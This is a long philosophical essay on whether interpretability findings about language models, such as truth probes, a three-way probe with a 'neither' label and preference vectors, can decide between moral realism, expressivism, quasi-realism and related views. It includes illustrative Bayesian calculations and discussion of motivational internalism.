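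One could distinguish the theories by writing BELIEF and TRUTH in capitals for the thick notions and saying that only realists apply them to morality. *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism* (2023) examines this idea and separates two questions that philosophers often treat as one: what distinguishes the theories if minimalism is correct, and what distinguishes them if expressivists accept minimalism and realists reject it. The capitals don't help with the first question, because minimalists recognise only one kind of truth. They might help with the second, but many minimalists say they cannot make sense of the thick notions. The paper concludes that no way of distinguishing the theories will satisfy both sides.

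Simpson points out that minimalists can understand a definition such as "a word represents a property if that property causes people to use the word". They just deny that moral words represent anything in that sense, or that this is what "represents" ordinarily means. Likewise, a researcher could define a belief as a state that responds to evidence and does not depend on what its holder wants, and look for such states in a model. The result would be informative even if philosophers still disagreed about who is entitled to use the word "belief".

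### Dreier's turn to explanation

Dreier's own solution was to stop asking whether there are moral facts and ask what they explain. Suppose that Edith said that abortion is wrong. Realists and expressivists agree that she said it, and can agree that there is such a property as wrongness. But Dreier thinks that they would complete this sentence differently:

*Edith's having said that abortion is wrong consists in nothing more than …*

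A realist will mention wrongness and say that Edith stands in some relation to it. An expressivist will mention only a practical attitude, such as her disapproval of abortion. Minimalism obliges expressivists to admit that wrongness exists, but not to use it to explain what Edith did.

The explanation in question is constitutive, not causal. A husband's death makes a woman a widow, whether he died of pneumonia or in a car crash. Shiller's account of how moral attitudes inherited the form of beliefs is causal, like an account of how the husband died, and so is the account of how training on text gave a model its moral verdicts. Neither explains what makes a state a moral judgment.

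Matthew Chrisman objected in 2008 that Dreier's test goes wrong for false beliefs. Suppose Ben believes that bribing a juror is permissible. If it isn't permissible, there is no such fact for Ben to stand in a relation to, so a realist cannot use one to explain his belief. Dreier can reply that the realist will mention the property of permissibility instead. But some beliefs concern things that do not exist. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier believed in a planet called Vulcan, and nobody doubts that this was a belief about how the world is.

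Error theorists cause the same difficulty. They can't use moral facts or properties to explain anything, so Dreier's test seems to count them as expressivists. Dreier accepts that the test separates realists from everyone else. The inference about models needs a different division, because it concerns whether moral judgments are beliefs, and error theorists agree with realists that they are.

### Leaving representation out of the explanation

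Simpson redraws the line so that realists and error theorists fall on the same side. Both explain moral judgment as a way of representing the world, and expressivists do not. The two orders of explanation for the word "wrong" might run like this:

- **Cognitivist:** wrongness causes people to use the word, so the word represents things as wrong, so it means *wrong*.
- **Expressivist:** sentences containing the word express disapproval or plans, so it means *wrong*, so it represents things as wrong.

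An error theorist can leave out the cause and start from representation, because a word such as "magical" can represent a property that nothing has.

This version also needed revision, because some cognitivists explain moral words by their causes and never mention representation. Simpson at first added that expressivists must also avoid anything to which representation might reduce. But that condition does not specify which notions count as representational. It also fails to exclude a philosopher who thinks that words do not really refer to anything but still explains "wrong" by what causes people to say it, and who is plainly not an expressivist.

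Simpson's later proposal is that expressivists explain moral judgments without mentioning their subject matter, which is what the judgments are about. This test also applies outside ethics:

| Explanation | Does it mention the subject matter? |
|---|---|
| "Stealing is wrong" has its meaning because it expresses disapproval of stealing | No |
| "Wrong" has its meaning because wrong acts typically cause people to use it | Yes, wrongness |
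| Believing that one thing causes another is expecting the second, given the first | No |
| Believing that an event has a certain probability is being ready to bet on it at certain odds | No |
| Believing that an event has a certain probability is believing that it would occur with a certain frequency in a long run of trials | Yes, on the view that probability is such a frequency |

Mentioning wrongness in this sense does not imply that it exists, any more than mentioning Vulcan implies that there is such a planet.

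Two of Simpson's test cases matter for experiments on models. One is Ridge's hybrid theory, on which someone who judges an act wrong both endorses a norm and believes that the act has a property that the norm concerns. Simpson counts this as expressivism because the belief is not about wrongness. A hybrid theorist would expect a moral judgment to have something in common with factual ones, because part of it is a factual judgment. A probe trained on statements about cities might respond only to that part.

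The other case is Ralph Wedgwood, a realist who explains moral concepts by their role in guiding choice. On his account, judging one option better than another commits a person to preferring it. Expressivists say much the same. Simpson classes Wedgwood as a cognitivist because he also explains these judgments in terms of *correct* preferences, and correctness belongs to the subject matter of ethics. That classification may be right, but the difference lies in the vocabulary of the explanation. If researchers found that a model's moral verdicts guide its choices, Wedgwood and the expressivists could both welcome the result.

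### Whether the new contrast collapses too

In *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism*, Golub argues that the turn to explanation fails, at least for anyone who is a deflationist about representation. The argument is a dilemma about what realists are supposed to use in their explanations.

Suppose the theories differ over whether moral claims get their meaning from representation in general, a relation between language and the world that holds for every subject. A deflationist about representation thinks that it never explains meaning, even for "There is a table in the hall". Leaving it out of the explanation of "Lying is wrong" therefore does not distinguish morality from furniture. Blackburn and Gibbard want to be quasi-realists about morality and realists about furniture, and they could not use this test to separate the two.

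Defining realism instead by a causal relation, often called tracking, would exclude some of the best-known realists. A deflationist can accept that tables cause people to talk about tables, but many realists don't think that anything similar is true of morality. Non-naturalists such as David Enoch hold that moral facts are not part of the natural world and cause nothing, so they reject a tracking account of moral words as firmly as expressivists do. Golub concludes that expressivists who accept deflation throughout may as well call themselves realists rather than quasi-realists.

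Simpson answers part of this by arguing that non-naturalists can still mention goodness even if it causes nothing, for example by saying that we have some basic acquaintance with it. Simpson grants that such accounts may be incompatible with minimalism, but does not think a solution has to make every theory compatible with it. The remaining disagreement is largely about what a solution should achieve.

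Golub's objection to tracking matters less for an experiment, which doesn't have to classify every realist correctly. A naturalist realist identifies wrongness with some natural property and says that this property causes our verdicts. Enoch makes no claim about what causes our verdicts, so a study of those causes cannot test Enoch's view.

Even so, evidence of tracking would be hard to interpret, for a reason Christine Tiefensee gave in 2016. Suppose that wrongness consists in causing pain. If pain causes our moral verdicts, then wrongness causes them. An expressivist can draw the same conclusion by accepting the supposition as a moral opinion. Simpson replies that the expressivist only has to deny that this causal link explains the meaning of "wrong".

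The same ambiguity would arise in a model. If researchers altered a representation of how much an act hurts someone and the model's moral verdict changed, a naturalist could say that the model detects wrongness, while an expressivist could say that it has acquired something like an aversion to pain. The intervention would show what produces the verdict, but not whether that cause is wrongness, which is partly a moral question.

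Chrisman instead looked for the difference in reasoning. He proposed that realists treat moral judgments as theoretical conclusions, which evidence supports, while expressivists treat them as practical conclusions, which support actions. Tiefensee objected that minimalists can call moral judgments theoretical too, and Simpson again answered that what matters is which feature explains their meaning. One could at least observe these features in a model by comparing how its moral and factual verdicts respond to evidence and how they affect what it does next. But a cognitivist can accept that moral beliefs also support actions, so finding both features would do little to decide between the theories.

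### Local and global expressivism

Huw Price distinguishes two senses of "representation". A judgment e-represents (the "e" suggests "environment") if it varies with something in its surroundings, as "There is a wasp in the room" should vary with the presence of wasps. It i-represents if it has the role in inference that lets people assert it, deny it and reason from it. The judgment about the wasp does both, but expressivists think that "Lying is wrong" only i-represents.

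Marks and Tegmark's probes for number comparisons also worked on Spanish vocabulary, and it is doubtful that numbers cause anyone to judge that 74 is larger than 61. Ying and colleagues found transfer to and from fiction, where the things described, such as hobbits, don't exist and so can't cause the judgment. What these sentences share looks more like i-representation than e-representation. A cognitivist can fairly reply that judgments about numbers are still beliefs, whatever causes them. But this means that the shared feature is not the causal contact with a subject that makes "There is a wasp in the room" such a clear example of a belief about the world.

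Price also thinks expressivists should extend their approach to all of language. Global expressivists do not use representation, in the general sense, to explain any part of language. They ask instead why we came to talk about numbers, causes or values, and what such talk does for us. Price can still allow that some vocabularies serve to track our surroundings. The difference between moral talk and talk about furniture is then one of many differences in function.

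Blackburn wants to keep the contrast local. Expressivists of this kind explain talk about tables partly by the presence of tables, but they explain talk about values without supposing that we respond to what he calls "an autonomous realm of values". *Minimalism and quasi-realism* gives a reason to think his view has to be local. He describes moral judgment as the projection of attitudes onto the world, and this metaphor makes sense only if some judgments are not projections.

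Simpson argues that minimalists can be expressivists about morality without being expressivists about everything. The opposing argument is that under minimalism representation never explains meaning, so expressivism, as the view that leaves representation out, is true of every subject. Simpson replies that minimalism extends only to notions that follow trivially from meaning, as "represents tables" follows from "means *table*". It does not follow trivially that tables cause people to use the word, so a minimalist can use this causal link to explain the meaning of "table" and deny that anything similar explains the meaning of "wrong".

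Local and global expressivism are both compatible with a model accepting moral and factual claims in the same way. Local expressivists also expect the two kinds of judgment to have different explanations. The facts that a factual judgment is about should help to explain it, whereas attitudes should explain a moral judgment. A model learns about tables, for example, mostly from text, so facts about tables would have to explain its judgments by way of the people who wrote about them. Global expressivists can agree with all this, but they would deny that it shows that only factual language is really representational.

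### Why some philosophers no longer want a solution

Joshua Gert argues that the version about subject matter also fails, because it overlooks non-reductive expressivists. An expressivist might hold that moral disapproval is a distinctive attitude that we cannot describe without using moral words. This explanation mentions wrongness, so Simpson's test would count the view as cognitivist. Earlier versions had overlooked other groups, such as error theorists and non-naturalist realists. Gert takes these repeated omissions as a sign that we may not want a solution. Global expressivism might turn out to be a form of non-naturalist realism.

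Golub also welcomes the merger, because a combined view would have both expressivism's good account of why moral judgments move people to act and realism's ability to do justice to moral truth and objectivity. Dreier draws a more limited conclusion. *The real and the quasi-real* (2018) surveys several ways to distinguish quasi-realism from non-naturalist realism and allows that different distinctions suit different purposes.

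Dreier's attitude seems right for designing an experiment. The useful line separates different causes or mental roles, even if it groups a few realists with the expressivists. Gert and Golub may be right that no line captures everything philosophers have meant by "realism", but it would still be worth knowing whether moral verdicts depend on motives in a way that factual ones do not.

### Wright's marks of realism

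Wright accepted that moral sentences are truth-apt and never expected truth to separate realists from their opponents. In 1992 he proposed that subjects in which sentences can be true may still differ in how realist a treatment they deserve, and he suggested several signs to look for.

One of these is cognitive command. A subject has it if we can know, without investigating the particular case, that any disagreement about it involves a cognitive fault, meaning a mistake in gathering or handling information. Disagreements that come from vagueness are excepted. If two people count the jurors and get different answers, at least one of them must have miscounted, looked from a bad angle or made some other such mistake. If they disagree about whether a joke is funny, there may be nothing wrong with either person's perception or reasoning. The fault has to be more than holding the wrong opinion.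 Otherwise the truth schema alone would guarantee one, since two people who contradict each other cannot both be right.

Testing whether models' moral disagreements last would not settle whether morality has cognitive command. Researchers could give the same information to pairs of models that disagree about a moral question, correct their errors of reasoning, and see whether they still disagree. A lasting disagreement would suggest that morality lacks cognitive command, but a realist could reply that one of the models is insensitive to a moral consideration and that this insensitivity is itself a cognitive fault. If every disagreement disappeared, that would not show that we could have known this in advance. Kozlowski and colleagues' political prompts don't settle the question either, because they changed the factual classifications as well as the moral ones.

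Another mark is how wide a range of things the facts explain, which Wright calls the width of their cosmological role. The wetness of some rocks explains why a walker believes they are wet, but it also explains why the walker slips and why lichen grows there, and these effects don't depend on anyone's beliefs about the rocks. Moral facts would have a wide role if they explained things in this way, without working through anyone's moral judgments. Some realists say that the injustice of slavery helped end it. Their critics answer that suffering, resistance and the belief that slavery was unjust are enough to explain why it ended.

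A model's activations are the wrong place to look for this mark. Representing an act as wrong may help a model predict that a character in a story will go to prison. But people send others to prison partly because they think the act was wrong, so the prediction depends on people's moral judgments and would not show that wrongness itself has a wide role.

### Which contrasts an experiment could bear on

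Some of these disputes are about what causes a moral judgment or what state of mind it is. Others would remain even if we knew everything about the psychology of the person or model:

| Contrast | What would differ in a mind | Could an experiment bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments as beliefs in Hume's sense, or as attitudes that motivate by themselves | Whether a verdict changes when motives change and the evidence does not | Yes |
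| Local expressivism or naturalist realism | Whether verdicts come from attitudes or from detecting a natural property | Partly: it could find the cause, but not whether the cause is wrongness |
| Expressivism or non-naturalist realism | Whether a practical attitude is part of the judgment | Partly: some non-naturalists also tie the two closely |
| Expressivism or Wedgwood's realism | Probably nothing, since both tie verdicts to preferences | No |
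| Realism or error theory | Nothing: both accept the same moral beliefs and disagree about whether any positive ones are true | No |
| Golub's combined view or quasi-realism | Nothing: the dispute is about whether to call the view realism | No |

Truth probes are best suited to measuring whether a mind accepts moral and factual sentences in the same way, but nothing in the middle column concerns this.

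The contrast in the top row is the most promising, but a causal link between motives and verdicts would not be enough to show that moral judgments are attitudes. Motives affect factual beliefs too. A supporter who wants a team to win may overestimate its chances, but the estimate is still a belief. The experiment therefore has to test whether motives affect moral verdicts more than factual verdicts of similar difficulty and uncertainty. It also has to change the right kind of motive, because Gibbard identifies moral judgment with planning, and people often plan to do things they would rather not do.

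Testing the claim that an attitude is *part of* the judgment would require removing the attitude and seeing what is left. Suppose a model lost whatever plays the role of disapproval but still gave the same verdicts, drew the same conclusions from them and distinguished Unwin's three sentences about Jon. An expressivist could answer that the model no longer makes moral judgments and only reports what people call wrong. Hare said something similar about people who use moral words without caring about what they describe.

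Such an answer may be correct in a particular case, but if expressivists can give it whatever the result, their claim about psychology has become a decision about how to use the words "moral judgment". The two sides would therefore have to agree beforehand on what counts as a moral judgment, using signs that don't presuppose either theory, such as the ability to follow mixed arguments and to apply moral words consistently to new cases.

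## Weighing the overlap as evidence

Cognitivists and quasi-realists can both explain why a model might represent "Lying to the jury is wrong" and "Paris is in France" as true in much the same way. The overlap could still favour one theory over the other if that theory gave us more reason to expect it.

### How evidence favours one theory over another

Suppose you wake up and find the street wet. Rain would almost certainly have made it wet, but so would the council, which washes the street on some nights. The wet street is therefore strong evidence that something happened overnight, but almost no evidence for rain over washing.

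For two theories A and B and a piece of evidence E, the rule is

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

P(A) is the prior, the probability of A before considering the evidence, and P(A | E) is the posterior, the probability of A afterwards. P(E | A) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if A is true. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence doesn't change how probable A is relative to B, however well A explains the evidence.

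No metaethical theory gives a probability that a probe will transfer, so the likelihoods here are a matter of judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* points out that the rule still holds when people disagree about likelihoods, although each person then has to apply it to their own likelihoods.

### What each theory leads us to expect

The table is based on the assumptions that a network tends to use one mechanism where one is enough and that the overlap is in assent. The published experiments have not established the second assumption. Relativism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs whose truth depends on the standards of some person or group, and subjectivism is one version of it.

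| Theory | Overlap to expect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | High | People believe moral claims and write about them as they write about their other beliefs |
| Error theory | High | People hold and express the same beliefs, even though the positive ones are false |
| Relativism | High | Moral judgments are still beliefs, though they may vary more with the speaker |
| Quasi-realist expressivism | High | People assert, deny and reason from moral attitudes as they do with beliefs |
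| Emotivism | Low | Moral sentences vent or stir feeling, so they have more in common with boos than with reports |

The overlap doesn't seem to count against error theory in the way it might against emotivism. Truth directions seem to follow what a model accepts, and error theorists agree that most people accept that lying is wrong. If the directions instead followed the actual truth, and error theorists were right, "Lying is wrong" would fall on the false side.

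Relativists might hope for a more distinctive pattern, in which moral verdicts change with the speaker while factual ones stay fixed. Kozlowski and colleagues did not find this pattern, since their political prompts changed both kinds of verdict.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose that someone starts out undecided between cognitivism and noncognitivism, and gives most of the noncognitivist half to quasi-realism:

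| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of overlap | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Quasi-realism | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Emotivism | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each posterior is the product in the fourth column divided by the sum of that column, 0.81. Emotivism loses three quarters of its probability, and the other two views gain. The likelihood ratio between cognitivism and quasi-realism is 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, so the odds between them rise only from 1.25 to 1.32. Multiplying those odds by ten would take about 40 independent results of this strength. Testing 40 models would not provide 40 independent results, because developers train their models on much the same text.

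Comparing cognitivism with noncognitivism as a whole gives a larger ratio. The average likelihood for the noncognitivist half is (0.34 + 0.02)/0.5 = 0.72, so the ratio is 1.25. But most of this support for cognitivism comes from the refutation of emotivism, which few noncognitivists now defend.

The likelihood of 0.2 for emotivism may also be too low. Emotivists know that people put moral sentences after "if" and call them true. They can say that this grammar misleads us about what the sentences do, and that a model trained on it would reproduce the error. The grammar does pose a problem for emotivism, the Frege–Geach problem, but that probably explains why the prior was only 0.1. Lowering the likelihood for the same reason would count the problem twice. With a likelihood of 0.7, emotivism's posterior would be 0.08, close to its prior.

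Doubt about what the experiments measured has a similar effect. If there is an even chance that the published transfer came from the goodness of the acts, and every theory gives such a result a probability of 0.7, the three likelihoods become 0.8, 0.775 and 0.45. Emotivism's posterior probability is then 0.06.

Even the 0.9 for cognitivism may be too high, because a model need not represent all beliefs alike. Ying and colleagues tested their non-ethical truth probes on sycophantic answers to science questions. In the largest model, the score was 0.74 before the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot and 0.62 after it. If a change in training can weaken the overlap between two kinds of factual statement, the amount of overlap we find depends partly on engineering. That lowers the likelihood of overlap under both cognitivism and quasi-realism.

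### Probes with a third answer

An ordinary probe cannot test the emotivists' claim that moral sentences are neither true nor false, because it scores every sentence on a scale from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe with a third category, "neither".

The dataset contains roughly 22,700 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some are true, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France", and some are false. A third category is about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program made up the names by recombining letter sequences from real ones, and any found to exist in searches of databases and the web were removed. These statements were meant to be ones that a model could not have learned anything for or against.

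The probe combines three classifiers, each trained to separate one category from the other two. It uses every token in a statement instead of just the last, and it can abstain if no single label fits. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested it on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. On new statements of the kind it was trained on, the probe averaged 0.96 for cities, 0.79 for medicines and 0.87 for words. On other kinds, the averages ranged from 0.62 (trained on cities, tested on medicines) to 0.90 (trained on words, tested on cities). Two-way probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false.

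They also shifted activations along the direction for "true". In 41 of the 48 combinations of model and subject, this affected the probability of the correct ending differently from that of a random ending. They did not shift activations along the direction for "neither", so the model may not use this third signal even if a probe can read it.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, showed that "neither" covers at least two kinds of statement. They added fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", to the same set. In the models' activations, statements with invented names lay close to ordinary true and false ones, while the fictional statements formed a separate cluster.

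They then retrained the probe with one group of "neither" statements relabelled as true, and counted how many real truths it stopped recognising:

| Subject | Invented names relabelled as true | Fiction relabelled as true |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Words | 32.7% | 4.1% |

The percentages are shares of all the true statements tested. For words, the 32.7 percent is nearly half of the truths the original probe had recognised. Dies and colleagues found the same order when they changed the prompt instead of the probe. When 100 statements about invented cities were placed before each question, models stopped accepting 36.3 percent of the true statements about real cities, compared with 26.1 percent when the added statements were about fictional cities.

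Moral sentences might also form their own cluster, but that would not be enough to support emotivism. Fictional statements form their own cluster, yet Ying and colleagues' probes for empirical truth still separated true fictional statements from false ones. A group of sentences can form a separate cluster and still divide into accepted and rejected along the same direction as other sentences.

It would be evidence for emotivism if the probe classified even undisputed moral verdicts as "neither". It would have to put both "Torturing a child for fun is wrong" and "Torturing a child for fun is fine" there, while still classifying undisputed facts as true and undisputed falsehoods as false. No other theory in the table leads us to expect this. If the result had a probability of 0.6 under emotivism and 0.05 under each of the other two theories, the probability of emotivism would rise from 0.1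 to 0.57. (An emotivist who expects models to follow the misleading grammar could not claim this support, having predicted the opposite.) The odds between cognitivism and quasi-realism would not change.

Nobody appears to have run this test. Neither study included moral sentences, and Dies and colleagues leave disputed claims to future work. The existing probe would not be a fair test because it learned the "neither" label from names that were new to the models, whereas moral sentences use familiar words such as "lying" and "wrong". A contested moral sentence might also be labelled "neither" because the model is uncertain about it, as it might be about a contested fact. In one example from Llama-3-8B, the classifiers gave no label to a sentence that made no factual claim, so abstention may be the result emotivists should look for.

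A better probe would learn its third category from familiar sentences that are neither true nor false. If these were all commands, the probe could learn to recognise their grammar, so they would also need to include declarative sentences such as "I promise to be there", which many philosophers think are used to do something rather than to report it. Researchers could then apply the probe to the four jury sentences and to equally uncertain moral and factual claims.

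### Whether quasi-realists explain the overlap too late

A cognitivist may think it unfair to treat the overlap as equally likely under cognitivism and quasi-realism. If moral judgments are beliefs, we should expect a model to represent them like other beliefs, whereas quasi-realists needed decades of work to explain why attitudes behave like beliefs.

Predictivism is the view that successful predictions support a theory more than facts it was adjusted to fit. Douglas and Magnus report considerable disagreement about it in *State of the field*. In its most extreme form, a theory gets no support from evidence it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives Colin Howson's counterexample. We draw many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and work out what share are black. We then propose that about the same share of all the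 tickets in the urn are black. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though we built it to fit them.

Patrick Maher's example supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, records the results and then guesses that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 outcomes in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads on the last toss, but most of us would trust the second person more, because that success suggests a reliable method of prediction.

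Blackburn, Gibbard and Schroeder developed expressivist accounts of moral logic after Geach and Searle had raised the Frege-Geach problem, so they were fitting their accounts to known facts about how people talk. None of them adjusted a theory to fit the activations of a language model. In that respect, the overlap is as new to quasi-realists as it is to cognitivists. However, the arguments deriving the overlap from each view also came after the experiments.

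Keynes thought that whether a hypothesis came before or after the evidence did not matter in itself. Predictions seem special, on his account, because someone who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has other grounds for it. Noncognitivists do have other grounds for their view, chiefly that moral judgments seem to move people to act. Their logical devices have less independent support, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that any of them works. Suppose the sceptic gives a 0.8 chance that at least one works, and takes the likelihood of the overlap to be 0.9 if one does and 0.2 if none does. The likelihood of the overlap under quasi-realism is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

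Cognitivists might add that their theory is simpler, since it needs only one kind of mental state for all declarative sentences. Sinclair (2012), in *The Pretensions of Moral Realism*, examines a related argument for realism. Some realists claim that only they can justify our practice of calling moral sentences true, negating them and reasoning from them. Others claim only that their justification is more natural. Sinclair argues that no available sense of "natural" makes this weaker argument work.

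That may go too far, because it is reasonable to want a simple theory. But we have to count everything a theory assumes and has to explain. Realists add moral facts, and cognitivists who think that moral judgments motivate people by themselves have to explain how a belief can do that. In any case, simplicity is a reason to give a theory a higher prior. Cognitivists who have already raised their prior for that reason cannot count simplicity again when the overlap is found.

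### Whether quasi-realism could fit any result

Popper complained that Freud's followers could explain any behaviour, and so never risked being wrong. Quasi-realists may seem to be in the same position, since they aim to agree with almost everything realists say about ordinary moral talk.

Probability puts a price on this kind of flexibility. The probabilities of finding overlap and of not finding it must add up to 1, so quasi-realists who claim 0.85 for overlap have only 0.15 left for its absence. If they would have been equally comfortable with either result, they should claim 0.5. With the other figures in the example unchanged, lower likelihoods for quasi-realism have these effects:

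| Likelihood of overlap given quasi-realism | Likelihood ratio in favour of cognitivism | Posterior for cognitivism | Posterior for quasi-realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

The figure of 0.5 seems too low. Quasi-realists say that people reason with moral sentences much as they do with factual ones, so it would be awkward for them if a model accepted the two in unrelated ways, or if undisputed moral verdicts were classified as "neither". They could blame either result on the assumption that networks economise, or on the choice of layer, since Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions vary greatly between layers. But cognitivists could make the same excuses, and could also say that moral beliefs have specialised directions, as beliefs on other subjects do.

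The two objections together might justify lowering the quasi-realist's figure to about 0.75, mostly because of doubts about the logic. The overlap would be strong evidence for cognitivism only if that figure were around 0.2, close to the one the example gives emotivism. Setting it that low would ignore what quasi-realists have said about moral language since the 1980s.

The complaint has some force for truth probes, but quasi-realism can still have testable consequences elsewhere, most obviously in the link between moral judgment and motivation.

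### What a win for cognitivism would leave open

Even if better evidence ruled out every form of noncognitivism, moral realism would not follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* describes cognitivism as something realists need, but error theorists and relativists accept it too.

We can divide the 0.5 for cognitivism in the example into 0.3 for realism, 0.1 for error theory and 0.1 for relativism. The overlap has a probability of 0.9 under each. If the probabilities of quasi-realism and emotivism both fell to zero, these three would rise to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Realism and error theory would both be twice as probable as before, so the odds of realism to error theory would still be three to one.

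The fact that the probe labels "Lying to the jury is wrong" as true does not show that the sentence is true. A model trained only on the writings of people who feared witches would probably treat "Witches can curse cattle" as true, and a probe trained on its representations of factual sentences might well label that sentence as true too.

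## Testing whether moral verdicts depend on preferences

If judging that lying is wrong consists in a practical attitude such as disapproval, as it does on the expressivist side of Dreier's contrast, then someone who stops disapproving of lying should also stop judging it wrong. Many cognitivists would allow the judgment to survive. Researchers can therefore learn more from what a model's moral verdicts depend on than from which probes transfer to them. To test this dependence, they have to change the model's preferences and see whether its verdicts change too.

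### Internalism and the amoralist

In its simple version, motivational internalism is the view that anyone who judges that they morally ought to do something necessarily has at least some motivation to do it (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011, *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*). Externalists say that the motivation comes from something other than the judgment, such as a separate desire to do what is right.

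Internalism is a premise in Hume's argument against moral belief. Moral judgments seem to express beliefs, they seem to motivate, and beliefs seem unable to motivate without a desire. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) reports that Michael Smith called the conflict between these claims "the moral problem". Noncognitivists reject the first claim, externalists the second, and some cognitivists the third.

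The usual counterexample to internalism is the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the amoralist as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but doesn't care about them. Possible real examples include people with severe depression, psychopaths, and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with this damage pass tests of moral thinking but seem unmoved by moral considerations, although critics question both claims. When Shaun Nichols asked people without philosophical training about psychopaths, most said that a psychopath can understand moral requirements without any motivation to meet them.

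Hare defended internalism by arguing that amoralists use "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call wrong. Others defend weaker versions of internalism. Conditional internalism requires motivation only in people who are psychologically normal, practically rational or morally perceptive. Under deferred internalism, a person can make a moral judgment without being motivated now, as long as related judgments, such as the person's own earlier ones or those of their community, do come with motivation.

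Most of this debate is about whether motivation follows judgment. If you decide that helping a stranger matters more than keeping a promise, you will usually stop wanting to keep the promise and want to help. This could be because a new belief produced a new desire, or because your judgment was a practical attitude all along. Researchers can rarely change a person's motive and leave everything else alone to see whether the judgment changes, but they can try this with a language model.

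### A direction that predicts what a model chooses

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured the preferences of Google's Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B by having each model choose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included mathematics, fiction and harmful requests. From the choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more the model tends to pick it. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations at the end of each task's text, and called the probe's list of weights the preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when the probe was trained without any tasks on the topic being tested.

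The vector also changed Gemma's choices between two tasks. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.99, depending on whether they subtracted or added the vector for that task. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The same kind of steering did not work in Qwen, so the causal evidence comes from one model.

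A probe like this might only have learned which topics a model likes. To test this, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed the persona, the character the prompt tells the model to play. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and used the probe to score replies that carried out the requests. With no persona, the harmful replies scored 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When the prompt described an evil character, the harmful replies scored 1.15 points higher. A comparison probe, trained on another model's summary of the text, rated harmful replies lower in both cases (by 3.23 and 1.01 points), so the wording alone does not seem to explain the reversal. The reversal was clean only in Gemma when the probe read the reply. In Qwen, and in both models when the probe read the request, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

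### Why geometry marks neither belief nor desire

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues took commonsense statements that both Gemma and Qwen could classify correctly, and either asked the model to say them or presented them as its own answer. True statements scored higher on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen true statement would outscore a randomly chosen false one about 91 percent of the time in Gemma and 82 percent in Qwen, and many truth probes do no better on unfamiliar material.

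When the prompt described a compulsive liar, the difference in Gemma changed from +1.9 to −1.84. The natural explanation is that the ordinary assistant prefers to say true things and the liar prefers to say false ones, so the vector separates truth from falsehood by tracking preference. Someone who had found this direction using sentences labelled true and false, without trying a liar's prompt, could easily have called it a truth direction. Lu and colleagues' valence-assent axis raises the same doubt, though it came from opinions about policy rather than from sentences labelled true and false.

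So a direction's location and the sentences it separates are not enough to show whether it carries a belief or a desire. Williams (2026) makes a similar point in *Do bots feel bad?* about research that claims to find pleasure and pain in language models. An internal state that switches between positive and negative in the right circumstances could be a preference, a judgment about what is valuable, a belief about how someone feels, or part of playing a role. To tell these apart, we need to know what else the state does.

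*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) describes a direction with a similar name but a different function. The paper used conversations in which Qwen3-8B had to work out a hidden rule from feedback, and compared activations before and after the model produced text that satisfied the rule. The resulting axis seems to track whether the model expects its current approach to succeed. Pushing activations towards high value on mathematics problems made the model less likely to go back and correct itself. Raising the value of an option listed in the prompt did not make the model choose it more often, whereas Gemma did choose a task more often when Gilg and colleagues added their vector to it. The value axis is closer to confidence, and so to belief, than to preference.

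### One circuit for many kinds of verdict

It helps to know whether language models have mechanisms specific to moral verdicts before testing whether those verdicts depend on preferences. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this with 227 pairs of short phrases, which five annotators checked. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs concern prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette, aesthetics, or evidence (verifying or simply trusting a surprising statistic). A further set contrasts good and bad things or situations that don't involve anyone's conduct.

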